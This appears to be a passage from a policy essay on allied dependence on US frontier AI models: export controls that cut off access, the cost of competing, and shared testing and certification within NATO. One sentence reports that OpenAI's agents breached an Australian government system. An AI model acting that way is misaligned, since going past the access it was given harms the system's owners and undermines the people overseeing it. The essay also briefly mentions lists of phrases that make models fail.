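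The American government issued the order because it feared that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report cited by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*. That fear may justify keeping the models from Chinese and Russian officers, but it does not explain why the order also covered British ones. Allied officials could not easily have checked the order's terms, because the American government had not published it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted.

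Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski write in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. Commerce first authorised release to specific trusted partners. It then ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

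Even a defence ministry with its own copy of the weights would have needed an American licence to receive the next version. The order also covered transfers within a foreign country, so the ministry might have needed permission to pass its copy to a contractor. NATO would be particularly exposed to a similar order on a model inside Maven, because citizens of 31 of its 32 members are foreign nationals.

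Few allies could avoid this problem by building their own frontier models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the annual cost of keeping up with the best developers multiplies by between 2 and 3.5 each year. At that rate, a country that could just afford to compete today would need between 8 and 43 times as much money in three years. Britain's £500 million unit to support domestic AI companies may produce useful specialised tools but is unlikely to close the gap with the best developers.

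Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated access guarantees, models running on national hardware, open models as a hedge and regional cooperation. Their paper is a draft that has not been peer reviewed, and they accept that the danger is mostly in the future, since attackers still succeed mainly through basic security failings. For defence users, access guarantees are the most valuable of these measures because only they address the American government's decisions while still providing the strongest models. The AUKUS partnership is a precedent. Under it, the United States exempted much of its defence trade with Britain and Australia from export licences in 2024. A similar exemption for frontier models could cover named allied agencies and guarantee a notice period before any withdrawal. A president could still break that guarantee, but would have to do so openly.

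### One standard for an alliance

Allies could share test results fairly easily. AISI and CAISI did so in July for the Chinese model Kimi K3, a week after its release. That case was politically easy because neither government had a supplier to protect. A joint report that found serious faults in GPT-6 Astra would be harder for Washington to sign.

Sharing would also save a lot of work. If expert scoring of one round of tests takes 500 hours, five countries that each test the same version spend 2,500 hours. If one of them runs the full test and the other four spend 100 hours each on their own material, the total falls to 900 hours. The four would still need their own tests, because a model that summarises English messages well may do badly in Estonian.

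Mutual recognition would go further, with Britain accepting an American certificate as if a British assessor had issued it. Governments already do this for ordinary IT security products under the Common Criteria arrangement, but only at fairly low levels of assurance and with exceptions for national security. JSP 936 would make full recognition difficult for AI, because a British officer must be satisfied that a foreign model meets British policy. The officer could rely on American error counts but would still have to judge whether they were acceptable. Because the American testing centre is under political pressure, an ally would be wise to ask for the error counts as well as the certificate.

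Permitted uses are the hardest part to share. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a British intelligence service such as GCHQ generally needs a warrant to keep and examine a large dataset about people who are mostly of no interest to it, even if it bought the data. A year of phone-location records for a whole city would almost certainly count as such a dataset. US law on bought data is much less settled, so a model that passes the same test in both countries could still be allowed to analyse those records in only one of them.

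American and British wording on weapons is closer. The American directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the British one "context-appropriate human involvement". Both phrases are vague enough that the allies may not notice a disagreement until they have to approve a target together. The British directive warns that partners may use AI in ways incompatible with British policy, and it covers AI outputs as well as models. A British officer in a joint headquarters might therefore have to ask how an American model produced a target list, and the answer might be classified.

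Secrecy would limit the sharing of models too. Under JSP 936, a model trained on classified data must be classified at least as highly as the data. If GCHQ retrained a commercial model on secret intercepts, it could not send the retrained model to every NATO member for testing, and the alliance's report on the original version would no longer fully apply. Allies would also hesitate to circulate a list of phrases that make a model fail, since a spy in any of the 32 governments could pass it to an enemy.

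A common standard could still cover definitions, test methods, update notices and incident warnings, while each country kept its own limits on use and secret tests. The warnings alone would be useful, since Australia waited 84 days to hear that OpenAI's agents had breached a government system. A small group that already shares intelligence, such as the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, could try the standard first. NATO could then add it to its certification scheme and require a certificate the next time it renews or replaces Maven.
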